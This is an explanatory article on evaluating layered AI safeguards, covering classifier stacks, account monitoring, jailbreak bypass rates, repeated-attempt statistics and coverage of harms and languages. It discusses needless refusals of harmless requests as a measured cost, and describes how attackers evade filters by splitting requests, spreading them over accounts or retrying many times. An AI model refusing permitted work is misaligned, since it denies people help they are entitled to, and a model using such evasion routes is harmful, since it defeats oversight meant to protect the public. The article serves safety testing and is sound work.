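# Layered safety evaluations for language models: coverage, bypass testing and reporting

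## The safeguards around a language model and the parts of a test suite

A layered safety evaluation tests a language model together with the filters and monitors around it. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write answers to requests. The evaluation mainly measures how often harmful requests get through and how often the system turns harmless ones away. AI companies run these tests on their own products, and so do outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute.

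Safeguard layers exist because the strongest models can do things that their developers do not want them to do for everyone. For example, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. Training a model to decline bad requests changes its surface behaviour but, with present-day methods, leaves the underlying capability in place, according to a report on safeguards by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop such models. Developers therefore add checks, called safeguard layers, before the model, after it, and on the user's account. The layers of a deployed system, working together in a fixed order, make up its safeguard stack.

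### One request on its way through the stack

Suppose a person with no background in computer security asks a chat assistant for working software that would shut down a hospital's network. Obtaining that software is the harmful goal, however the person words the request.

An input filter checks the request first. It is usually a classifier, a smaller AI model that sorts text into what the system may handle and what it may not. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system in which the input classifier runs on every request, rejects harmful ones immediately and logs each incident. Real filters may read more than the latest message. On Anthropic's Claude Fable models, the checks also cover files, web search results and the assistant's stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block (Anthropic,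 *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*). The input filter has to judge from the request because the answer does not exist yet, and a security engineer at the hospital might ask for something very similar in order to test its defences.

If the filter lets the request pass, it reaches the model, whose training should lead it to refuse. The model can use the whole conversation, including context that a quick filter would miss. It usually has no access to what the same person asked last week or is asking from a second account. Some developers partly compensate for this. OpenAI, for example, switches the model to a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it has assessed as higher risk, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

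If the model starts to answer anyway, an output filter checks the text as the model produces it. This filter has better evidence than the layers before it, because any harmful content is in the text it checks. But a harmful answer can look innocent on its own. Earlier output filters had this weakness, and *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on Anthropic's filters, describes a replacement that evaluates each answer in the context of the full conversation.

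Checking all traffic closely takes a lot of compute, so developers often split the work into stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a design in which a probe of the model's internal activity, which needs very little compute, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. OpenAI's similar system for Astra uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations on sensitive topics and a slower reasoning model to decide whether to block. In some higher-risk uses, the system also pauses the answer mid-stream while a second check runs. If the stronger check receives only what the first check escalates, it cannot catch what the first check missed.

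When Fable's filters block a request about offensive hacking, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Testers therefore have to decide beforehand how to score such an answer. If the request was harmful, it makes sense to judge the text itself, since the weaker model might still give something dangerous. If the request was harmless, recording it only as "answered" hides the fact that the user got a weaker model than the one they chose.

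The last layer monitors accounts. It collects flags over time, and an account that crosses a threshold goes to automated and sometimes human review. OpenAI says Astra users may face extra monitoring, a more restrictive configuration, loss of some capabilities, suspension or a ban. This layer can detect patterns that no single exchange reveals. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some classifiers miss harmful activity when a user divides it into steps that look benign or spreads it over several accounts. Account monitoring helps detect activity divided into steps, but it helps much less when the activity is spread over several accounts, unless the company also checks who its customers are.

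It also acts late, often after the user has the answer. OpenAI accepts some of that risk in biology because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so that refusals, blocks and bans together become a serious obstacle. The argument is reasonable for long projects but would be weaker where a single answer is enough to do the damage.

### Testing the model and testing the system

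A model test sends requests straight to the model with the other layers switched off, while a system test sends them through the whole stack, as a customer would. The results can differ widely, and published figures often come from model tests.

In *Path to Astra*, for instance, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking-related tests built to defeat refusal, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure covers only the model's own refusals, so it doesn't mean that 8.5% of such requests would succeed in ChatGPT. According to the system card, this kind of test "only measures one layer of robustness in our safety stack". Other layers might catch many of the remaining requests, but they might also miss the same ones that the model missed, a tendency known as correlated failure. Nobody can therefore work out the stack's performance by multiplying the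 layers' separate scores.

On a given set of requests, adding a layer that only blocks can only reduce the number of harmful answers and increase the number of harmless requests that go unanswered. Testing the model alone therefore tends to make a product look less safe than it is, and less likely to leave harmless requests unanswered.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, so one test of the model with its filters off cannot describe both products. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report on each major deployment configuration rather than once per model. It also finds that current evaluations largely focus on the model and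 leave parts of the stack, such as access controls and monitoring after release, unexamined.

Tests of the model alone are still useful. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing layers both separately and together, because separate tests show where a weakness lies, while combined tests can expose faults in how components interact, even when each works properly alone. If an input filter blocks nearly every harmful prompt, a system test barely exercises the model's refusals. Without separate tests, a developer who later loosens the filter will rely on refusals that nobody has tested against many such prompts. OpenAI ran both kinds of test on Astra. Its searches against the model with safeguards in place still found new ways to get help with developing exploits, and the company then added protections against them.

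Account bans are awkward to include in a full test because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses, and the results become erratic. Clymer and colleagues suggest that, in the main evaluation, the system should tell testers when it would have banned them but let them continue. A second team measures how long it takes to get back in after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the main result for each ban. If a tester needs 10 hours to obtain the harmful answers and would have lost four accounts on the way, and each new account takes 5 hours to get, the developer records 30 hours. This total assumes that the second team's estimate holds for real attackers, some of whom would use illegal means that testers cannot try. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement to account for those means.

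### The four parts of a suite

A test suite for a safeguard stack needs harmful requests, matched harmless requests, attempts to get past the layers, and a grader.

The harmful requests represent the goals that the safeguards should block. Specialists in the relevant danger normally write them, because the list has to follow the steps a real attacker would need help with. A list of crude or obvious requests would mostly measure whether the system recognises alarming words.

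Matched harmless requests cover the same subjects for legitimate purposes. In the hospital example, a network administrator might ask how destructive software spreads so they can contain it. Small talk would not be a suitable match because it contains nothing a filter should block. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which introduces a test of biology safeguards from the nonprofit research group SecureBio, explains the difficulty in that field, where knowledge that helps a graduate student rescue a failing experiment or a laboratory make a vaccine can also help someone misuse biology.

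An attempt is one try at a harmful goal, and testers may try the same goal many times. Some testers work from a list written in advance, while others change their approach after each response. In both cases, the result depends on the attempt budget, meaning the tries, hours or money allowed per goal. Clymer and colleagues want testers to have at least the access and resources of the attackers they stand in for, so that the test errs on the side of caution.

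Finally, the grader, a person or another model, decides whether each answer is harmful enough to count as a bypass. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, the grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answer would be without safeguards). To count bypasses on such a scale, someone must also choose a cut-off.

### Two rates that need each other

A bypass is an attempt that gets past every layer and yields an answer that meets the stated criterion of harm. If 6 of 200 attempts are bypasses, the bypass rate is 3%. Research papers call this the attack success rate. The share of requests that a filter fails to block is not a bypass rate because, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out, a request that gets past a filter must still elicit something harmful from the model.

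The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system fails to answer. If the system receives 400 harmless requests and fails to answer 20, the rate is 5%.

A useless system can have a bypass rate of zero if it refuses everything, or a false refusal rate of zero if it answers everything. Anthropic came close to the first case for biology when it launched Claude Fable 5. It deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model, because it judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user substantial help. A very low bypass rate for biology at launch would have been little evidence of how well the filter distinguished dangerous questions from ordinary ones, because it was stopping nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's testing.

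SecureBio's results for Astra show why the two rates should be reported together. The protected system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer benign requests, 95.3% compared with 99%, so the false refusal rate rose from 1% to 4.7%. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful the answers that the extra refusals prevented would have been. The remaining 17.1% is not a bypass rate, because answers that are not refusals can vary a good deal in risk, as SecureBio noted when it assessed Sol.

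Overall rates can also hide what happens in one field. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely and needlessly refused fewer requests. In biology, though, the company's model-level tests in the system card found slightly more needless refusals than with Sol. The choice of harmless requests matters just as much. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. Most of that traffic is presumably unrelated to dangerous subjects, so a virologist could be refused far more often.

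### From a policy sentence to a decision

Rates become useful once somebody has decided what the safeguards are for. AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process in five steps, which the institute wrote for developers of advanced models:

1. State the requirement that the safeguards have to meet, preferably with the attackers in question and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some keep a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep dangerous users from reaching it at all, and some maintain the others over time.
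3. Gather evidence that they work, from attempts to defeat them, fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks. Third parties should collect some of this evidence or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because attackers find new methods.
5. Judge whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, and write down why.

The other steps depend on the first. The institute's example starts with a typical usage policy rule that users may not use the model for malicious cyber attacks. Because this rule applies to users, no test of the system could show that the system had broken it. The institute rewrites it as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. This is better, but a tester still would not know which users and attacks to consider or how much persistence to allow for.

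A testable version might specify an attacker with little or no experience in computer security, less than $30,000 and one ordinary account. In 100 hours of trying, this person must not be able to get help as good as the unprotected model would give on more than 2 of 40 listed steps towards shutting down a hospital's network. The description of the attacker and the comparison with the unprotected model follow Clymer and colleagues; the other numbers are illustrative. The attacker's profile determines what access the testers need, the hours set the attempt budget, the attack on the hospital network defines the goals, and the comparison gives the grader a standard. A second requirement should cap the false refusal rate on matched requests, because otherwise the developer could pass by switching the assistant off.

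Reassessment deserves more attention than its fourth position suggests, because safeguards can change soon after they are tested. Results for such safeguards need a date. A July 2026 test of Fable 5's biology filter, for example, describes a filter that Anthropic replaced in August. In the hypothetical system described by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours, keeps testers working after release, and commits to correcting a rising risk within a month.

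The fifth step remains the hardest. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* raises the question of which measurements developers should use and what value is good enough for a given level of risk. Clymer and colleagues propose converting the time that attackers lose to safeguards into an estimate of how much harm the deployed system would add. Their calculation still relies on experts' judgement of how long attackers would persist, but it at least makes that judgement explicit, so others can dispute it. GovAI's report says that there is no agreed way to judge safeguards yet.

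Evidence about safeguard stacks, and about how people report and read the results, comes in several kinds.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Measurement theory | What does a bypass rate count, and when can one compare two of them? |
| Fixed prompt sets | How does the system handle a known list of requests, and which harms does the list omit? |
| Grader studies | How reliably do people or models decide that an answer is a bypass? |
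| Controlled experiments on stacked safeguards | What does each added layer contribute, and do the layers miss the same inputs? |
| Tests with adaptive attackers | How much access, knowledge, time and money does a bypass take? |
| Observation of systems in public use | What gets through in practice, and how severe is it? |
| Surveys of published safety reports | Which results and test conditions do developers disclose? |
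| Experiments on readers | What do people without technical training conclude from the figures? |

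## What a bypass rate measures

A tester can raise or lower a system's bypass rate without changing the system. Allowing more attempts per goal raises the rate, and so does choosing easier goals or counting vaguer answers as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of bypass rates therefore often fail to support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack works better. They base this argument on measurement theory, which social scientists use to quantify loose concepts such as intelligence or democracy.

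### The quantity behind the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a bypass rate is an estimate, and that anyone who relies on one should be able to say what it estimates. Their example is a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the usual one. The percentages describe exactly what happened in the trial, but they are only estimates for patients outside it, whom doctors care about.

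Their answer is a probability, which a threat model defines. The threat model has three parts:

- The success criterion settles which answers count as harmful.
- The distribution of goals settles which harmful goals are of interest and how much weight each one gets.
- The conditions cover what helps or limits the attacker, such as access, knowledge and resources.

The requirement for the hospital network specified a standard for harmful help, a list of steps, and an attacker with limited skill, money and time. If any of these changes, the probability changes. The same system might usually stop this attacker but often fail to stop a professional team with a year to spend.

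Testers also need a rule for combining attempts into one figure. In research papers, "attack success rate" usually means the share of goals that an attack reaches, not the share of attacks that succeed, as the name suggests. Papers also differ on what counts as reaching a goal.

| Counting rule | What the rate measures |
|---|---|
| Count every attempt | Share of all attempts that end in a bypass |
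| One attempt per goal | Share of goals that a single attempt reaches |
| Any of *k* attempts | Share of goals with at least one bypass in *k* attempts |
| Best single method | Share of goals reached by whichever one method works on the most goals |

Papers use the same name for several of these measures, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that many leave the definition ambiguous and omit the calculation from their published code. Readers often cannot correct the problem because they would need a record of individual attempts.

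### When two rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of rates is meaningful when the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

Comparing bypass rates across kinds of harm may not be meaningful. If a system's safeguards fail on 10% of goals about fraud and 30% of goals about weapons, the system may be weaker on weapons, or the weapons requests in the test may have been easier to get past the safeguards. Adding more requests of the same kind would not settle which, just as adding patients would not fix a medical trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. The comparison makes more sense if both sets of requests reflect what users really ask, because the two rates then describe how the system behaves in use.

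A bypass rate can mislead if answering the test requests wouldn't clearly break the rule being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test OpenAI's rule on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly violate the rule in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high bypass rate on such a list is weak evidence of danger. Grader error can also distort a comparison between systems, especially if the grader makes more mistakes on one system's answers than on another's.

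The two conditions are sufficient for a meaningful comparison, but a comparison that misses one of them can still be informative if the mismatch between the tests could not have produced the difference in results. Suppose the same attack, with the same goals and grader, bypasses system A on 10% of goals within 392 attempts and system B on 30% within one attempt. Giving A fewer attempts could not have raised its rate, so, leaving chance variation aside, A resisted that attack better.

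### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a goal ends in a bypass. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one bypass is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p* = 1%), an attacker has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 98% chance in 392, even though the system is equally resistant to each attempt.

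Huang and colleagues reported a score of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for a rival against the same model, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first score came from generating 392 answers per goal and judging the most promising one, while the rival was given a single answer per goal. The scores therefore don't show which attack is better. Giving both attacks 392 answers would have been fairer, although the total effort might still have differed because the rival also needs a lot of computation to prepare its attempts.

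Repeating an unaltered request can succeed surprisingly often. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, each allowed about 50 attempts per goal, with a baseline that sent each request unaltered and only once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts as well, using Llama 2 7B Chat, an older and fairly small model, with settings that made its answers vary widely. The share of requests with at least one successful answer was 0.83, compared with 0.31 for the original one-attempt baseline on that model and 0.88 for the best attack method. The graders were not identical, and the request list included the doubtful political requests, so 0.83 is a poor measure of how dangerous the model was. The result is still good evidence that many elaborate attacks owed much of their apparent advantage to extra attempts.

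These experiments tested a model without filters, and repeated attempts may help an attacker less against a full safeguard stack. An input filter usually gives the same result for the same text, and account monitoring can make later attempts harder because flags accumulate. But attackers who learn between attempts may raise their success rate faster than the formula predicts. Measuring the effect of repetition on a deployed system is more reliable than calculating it from a one-attempt rate.

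### Why an average can mislead

The formula applies to a single goal, and success rates vary between goals. Suppose two systems each have an average success rate of 1% when tested with one attempt per goal. In the first, attempts always succeed for 1% of the goals and never for the rest. In the second, every attempt has a 1% chance of success, whatever the goal. A test with one attempt per goal would probably not distinguish the two systems, but repeated attempts would achieve more goals only in the second.

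| Attempts per goal | 1% of goals always give way | 10% of goals give way 10% of the time | Every goal gives way 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 392 | 1% | 10% | 98% |

A developer could fix a weakness concentrated in a few harmful goals by finding those goals and strengthening the safeguards against them. If the weakness is spread evenly across goals, fixing a few would leave most of it in place, and an attacker who kept trying would eventually get help with almost any goal.

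Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in a larger version of Llama 2. They changed the settings that control how much the model's answers vary and made 49 attempts at each of 100 goals under each setting. The one-attempt rate stayed at around 0.2 for most settings, but the share of goals reached at least once rose as the answers became more varied. Many goals had become harder to reach on any one attempt, but more had moved from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which adds up over 49 attempts.

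Rankings can therefore change with the attempt budget. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that did worse with a single attempt had overtaken the other by the 15th. Benchmarks allowing one attempt and 15 attempts would rank the two attacks in opposite orders, and each ranking would be correct for its budget.

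Extrapolating from a small budget to a large one is also risky. Feng and colleagues tried the obvious method of putting each goal's success rate over 100 attempts into the formula to predict the result of 1,000. The predictions were too low, by 12 percentage points on average. One reason is that a goal with no bypass in 100 attempts gets an estimated chance of zero, so its predicted rate is zero for any number of attempts. Its real chance might be one in 500, which would give an attacker about an 86% chance of at least one bypass in 1,000 attempts.

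Their alternative estimates the spread of chances across all the goals at once, using the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves. Under this model, the share of goals that the attacker has not reached shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of attempts and α is smaller when more goals have chances close to zero. If 40% of goals remain after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% remain after 1,000. This method reduced the average error to 1.7 points. Each estimate of α applies only to one combination of attack, system, grader and goals, so a developer who changes any of them has to estimate it again.

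Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on this kind of testing, suggests reporting the distribution of success chances across goals instead of a single rate. If attempts are independent, that distribution is enough to work out the rate for any number of attempts. Estimating the distribution takes repeated attempts at every goal, which is expensive when human experts make them.

### A worked example with 200 goals

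Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of 200 goals, and 12 of the 1,000 attempts are bypasses, spread across 9 goals. The bypass rate is 1.2% per attempt (12 out of 1,000) and 4.5% per goal (9 out of 200). The per-attempt rate is closer to the chance that any one attempt works. A developer concerned about an attacker who can try five times will find the per-goal rate more useful.

The 200 goals are a sample of the goals an attacker might have, so another sample would probably give a somewhat different rate. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers drew many such samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice when bypasses are rare, because the simplest textbook formula can produce limits below zero. With *r* as the measured rate, *n* as the number of goals and *z* = 1.96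 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *r* = 0.045 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from about 2.4% to 8.3%. The result is therefore compatible with true rates that differ by a factor of more than three, even though the tester made 1,000 attempts.

Attempts at the same goal are not independent, so putting all 1,000 attempts into the formula gives too narrow an interval for the per-attempt rate, about 0.7% to 2.1%. Some goals are easier than others, so a bypass on the first attempt at a goal makes a bypass on the second more likely. The attempts may also share wording, or the tester may have learned from the earlier ones.

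The example shows signs of this. The 12 bypasses fell on nine goals, so some fell on goals that the tester had already reached. If the bypasses had landed at random among the 1,000 attempts, they would have fallen on nearly 12 different goals on average, and on nine or fewer less than 1% of the time. Similarly, the repeated-attempt formula, applied to the 1.2% average, predicts that five attempts would reach 5.9% of goals, but the tester reached 4.5%.

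Statisticians call this clustering. A common correction multiplies the variance of the rate by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per goal and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same goal. Suppose six of the nine goals had one bypass each and three had two. The correlation is then about 0.12, and the 1,000 attempts carry about as much information on the per-attempt rate as 680 independent ones. If the 12 bypasses had instead been on only three goals, with four on each, the 1,000 attempts would carry about as much information as 250 independent ones.

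Ignoring such groups can mislead a buyer choosing between models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignore them give biased estimates and may make models appear to differ when they don't. The goals can form groups too. If a test's 200 goals are variations on 20 themes, even the interval of 2.4% to 8.3% is too narrow.

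If a tester has money for 1,000 more attempts, trying new goals would usually narrow the interval more than retrying old ones. Retrying the old goals would instead show how well the system withstands repeated attempts.

### What zero bypasses allows

Suppose that testers make 300 independent attempts and none is a bypass. The true rate could still be above zero. To find a reasonable upper limit, one looks for the rate at which a run of 300 failures would happen only 5% of the time:

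(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

The solution is *p* = 0.99%, so the 95% upper limit is about 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of independent trials. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials.

If the bypass rate were at the 1% limit for every goal, an attacker with 100 independent attempts at one goal would have a 63% chance of reaching it. The limit is also weaker if the test attempts were not independent. If the 300 attempts were five at each of 60 goals, a cautious tester would count 60 trials, which puts the upper limit on the share of goals reached within five attempts at about 5%.

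In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 and collected one answer to each. None of their three graders found a bypass. By the calculation above, the one-attempt rate could still be as high as about 6%. When they collected 100 answers per request, one grader, another language model, found at least one bypass for half of the requests, and the other two graders counted more. An informal manual check found bypasses for about 42%. The initial result of zero was accurate for one attempt per request, but it would have been a poor guide to what a persistent user could obtain.

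### Attacks nobody tried

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which goals were sampled and how the system responded. It describes what would probably happen if the testers repeated the same kind of test. It contains no information about attack methods they never used.

Suppose the testers with zero bypasses in 300 attempts used only methods the developer already knew about. A month later, somebody finds a method that works on 80% of goals. The upper limit of 1% was correct for the methods tested, but more attempts with those methods would not have made it apply to the new one. An attacker can use the new method every time, so the average over the older methods hardly matters to them.

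Even small differences between methods affect the bypass rate. In one experiment in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026), the best single version of an attack succeeded on 17% of goals, while all the tested versions together succeeded on 43%.

High and low rates should therefore be interpreted differently. If testers with ordinary access reach 40% of the goals in an afternoon, and the grader has judged the answers correctly, attackers with the same access and skill can probably do at least as well. If the testers reach none, the safeguards may be strong, or the testers may have lacked skill, time or imagination. The rate alone doesn't show which, so a report of a low rate needs to describe who the testers were and what resources they had.

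### Official guidance on the statistics

Government bodies have begun to publish advice on the statistics of AI evaluations, but most of it covers tests of what models can do. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft on automated tests with fixed questions, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited public comment until the end of March.

A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, followed in February. It separates performance on the questions in a test from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population have wider intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test but not on the wider population. In the 200-goal example, the interval of 2.4% to 8.3% is for the wider population.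 A developer who cares only about those 200 goals has less uncertainty to report, but can conclude less about other goals an attacker might have.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to run several trials per question, report standard errors or intervals, and document how they combined the trials. It also suggests choosing statistics to fit the purpose, such as the average for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk. But it explicitly excludes safeguard testing from its scope.

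Most of this advice applies easily to bypass rates, but the idea of a typical question fits them badly. An average over similar questions is a sensible summary of a mathematics test because nobody is trying to find the ones the model gets wrong. An attacker, however, is looking for prompts on which the model fails. Developers who follow the official advice will describe sampling uncertainty better, but they still have to decide for themselves which attackers and methods to include.

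### Where the rate is useful

Bypass rates are much easier to interpret when a developer tracks one system over time, using the same goals, methods, attempt budget and grader in every run. The rate may still misestimate real-world risk, but many of its errors will be similar before and after a change to the system, so the difference between runs can be informative even when neither rate is reliable by itself.

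Using the same goals also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the developer in the 200-goal example updates an output filter and repeats the test. This time the bypass methods reach only three goals, all among the original nine. Six goals have changed from reached to not reached, and none have changed in the other direction. If the update had made no difference, each change would have been equally likely to go either way, and all six would have gone the same way only about 3% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the new filter helps against these methods on these goals. Taken separately, the two results would look inconclusive, because the new interval of about 0.5% to 4.3% overlaps the old one.

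The protocol has to stay frozen in practice as well as in writing. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which the developers train a new version of a system on the test material without the evaluators' knowledge, so the score no longer measures the same thing even though the procedure is identical. Something similar could easily happen with safeguards, since a developer who sees nine failures will naturally want to fix those nine. It helps to keep a second set of goals private and use it only for measurement. A new version of the grader can also shift the rate, so the developer should save the old answers and regrade them with the new version.

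Comparing different systems is reasonable when one team tests them together with matched goals and budgets and checks the grader on each system's answers. Some testing doesn't need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that aims to show a weakness exists, because a single confirmed bypass is enough for that.

For tests that do produce a rate, Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting it at several attempt budgets instead of one. In their own results on one model, an attack that led another by 32 percentage points fell 50 points behind it after they changed the number and arrangement of attempts. In the 200-goal example, the tester could report the share of goals reached after each of the five attempts. This requires no extra attempts and shows whether the rate was still rising at the fifth.

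## Fixed prompt sets and what they cover

A fixed prompt set is a list of test requests that evaluators write in advance and send unchanged to every system they test. It takes little effort to run, and a developer can repeat it after each update and compare the results fairly. But the results apply only to requests like those on the list. For example, a company could report a bypass rate of 2.5% on 1,000 requests that are all English questions about credit card fraud.

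Coverage is how much of the stated range of harms, request styles, languages and users the tests include. A table is the simplest way to check it.

### Building a coverage table

The rows of a coverage table are the kinds of harm that the safeguards should prevent. The columns are features of a request that might change how the system handles it:

- **Request style:** the user may ask directly or disguise the request.
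- **Language:** safety training can work less well outside English, particularly in languages with little training text, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).
- **Number of turns:** a turn is one message and its answer, and a harmful goal may only become clear after several.
- **Tool use:** a system that can run code or send emails can do harm itself, as well as describe how to do it.
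- **User type:** some users want to hurt others, while some are at risk of hurting themselves.

The table below shows a hypothetical test of a public chatbot. The first column of results is a baseline, in which an adult asks directly, in English, in one turn, and the chatbot has no tools. Each later column changes one of those features. Each cell gives the number of bypasses out of total attempts.

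| Harm | Baseline | Disguised | In Hindi | Several turns | With tools | Teenage user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2 of 300 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 | untested | 0 of 50 |
| Hacking | 1 of 150 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | untested | untested |
| Weapons | 0 of 100 | 1 of 20 | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Self-harm | 0 of 50 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 | untested | untested | untested |

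The overall bypass rate is 2.5% (25 out of 1,000), but 12 of the 25 bypasses came from just 20 requests about self-harm in Hindi. With so few requests, the Wilson interval for the bypass rate on these requests is wide, from 39% to 78%, but even 39% would be a serious failure. Small samples also make some of the good results less reassuring, because the true rate could still be as high as 14% when there are no bypasses in 20 attempts.

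Ten of the 24 cells are untested. Nobody tested any of the harms with tools, or self-harm requests from teenagers. The developer of a public chatbot should probably test those requests from teenagers before adding another fraud request. Writing "untested" in these cells helps because readers easily mistake a blank for a zero.

The table also has no cells for combinations, such as a disguised request in Hindi. With four harms and two options for each of the five features, a full table would have 4 × 2⁵ = 128 cells, and this test covered 14 of them. Ten languages instead of two would raise the total to 640. Few developers could fill such a table, so a reasonable compromise is to test each feature separately and then add combinations where specialists expect problems or where one feature has already caused bypasses. In this example, the developer would start with combinations that include Hindi.

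Translating an existing list is the quickest way to fill the language columns. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test with government bodies from Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the automated graders disagreed materially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A rate for one of those languages can therefore be wrong even if the prompts are good. Translated lists also keep the original writers' idea of what people do wrong, so a list written about American tax scams still covers American tax scams when it is translated into Telugu.

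### Weights and the size of the set

An overall rate is a weighted average of the cells. If nobody chooses the weights, the number of attempts in each cell decides them, and that number often reflects which prompts were easiest to write. The same results give quite different totals under other weights:

| Weighting | Overall bypass rate |
|---|---|
| Every attempt counts equally | 2.5% |
| Every harm counts equally | 4.3% |
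| Every tested cell counts equally | 6.0% |

The right weights depend on what the total is for. To estimate how often users receive harmful answers, a developer would weight each cell by how common such requests are in real use. Weapons would then add almost nothing to the total, because few people ask about them. To estimate how much harm the system might do, the developer would also need to weight by severity, and one bypass on weapons might count for more than a hundred on fraud. Severity weights are partly guesswork, so it makes sense to publish the result for each cell along with the total.

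Weighting cannot make up for the untested cells. If all 24 cells counted equally, the overall bypass rate could be anywhere from 3.5%, if no attempt in the untested cells succeeded, to 45%, if every attempt did.

Adding more prompts of the same kind does not help either. Suppose the developer adds 1,000 direct requests about fraud, and the system fails on 0.7% of them, as before. The overall failure rate drops from 2.5% to about 1.6%, and the developer can now report 2,000 prompts, but the system is no safer and the test covers nothing new. Large numbers of runs can be misleading in a similar way. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers 19 attack methods, 29 defences and 19 ways of grading, which can be combined in a great many ways, but every combination starts from the same 342 harmful requests in 12 categories.

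Averages hide failing categories in real results too. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports average safety scores ranging from 52.4% to 86.2% for individual models. Averaged across the models, the score was 95.7% for misinformation but only 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. A company choosing a model to handle customer records would learn little from the overall score.

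### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The rows of a coverage table come from a harm taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm a test might cover. Developers used to choose their own lists and tests. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), an early attempt at a standard, combined five benchmarks covering six kinds of risk. It noted that by March 2024 only 12 of 102 published safety benchmarks had been used on leading models.

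In *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. Four of them, FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, are public. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques.

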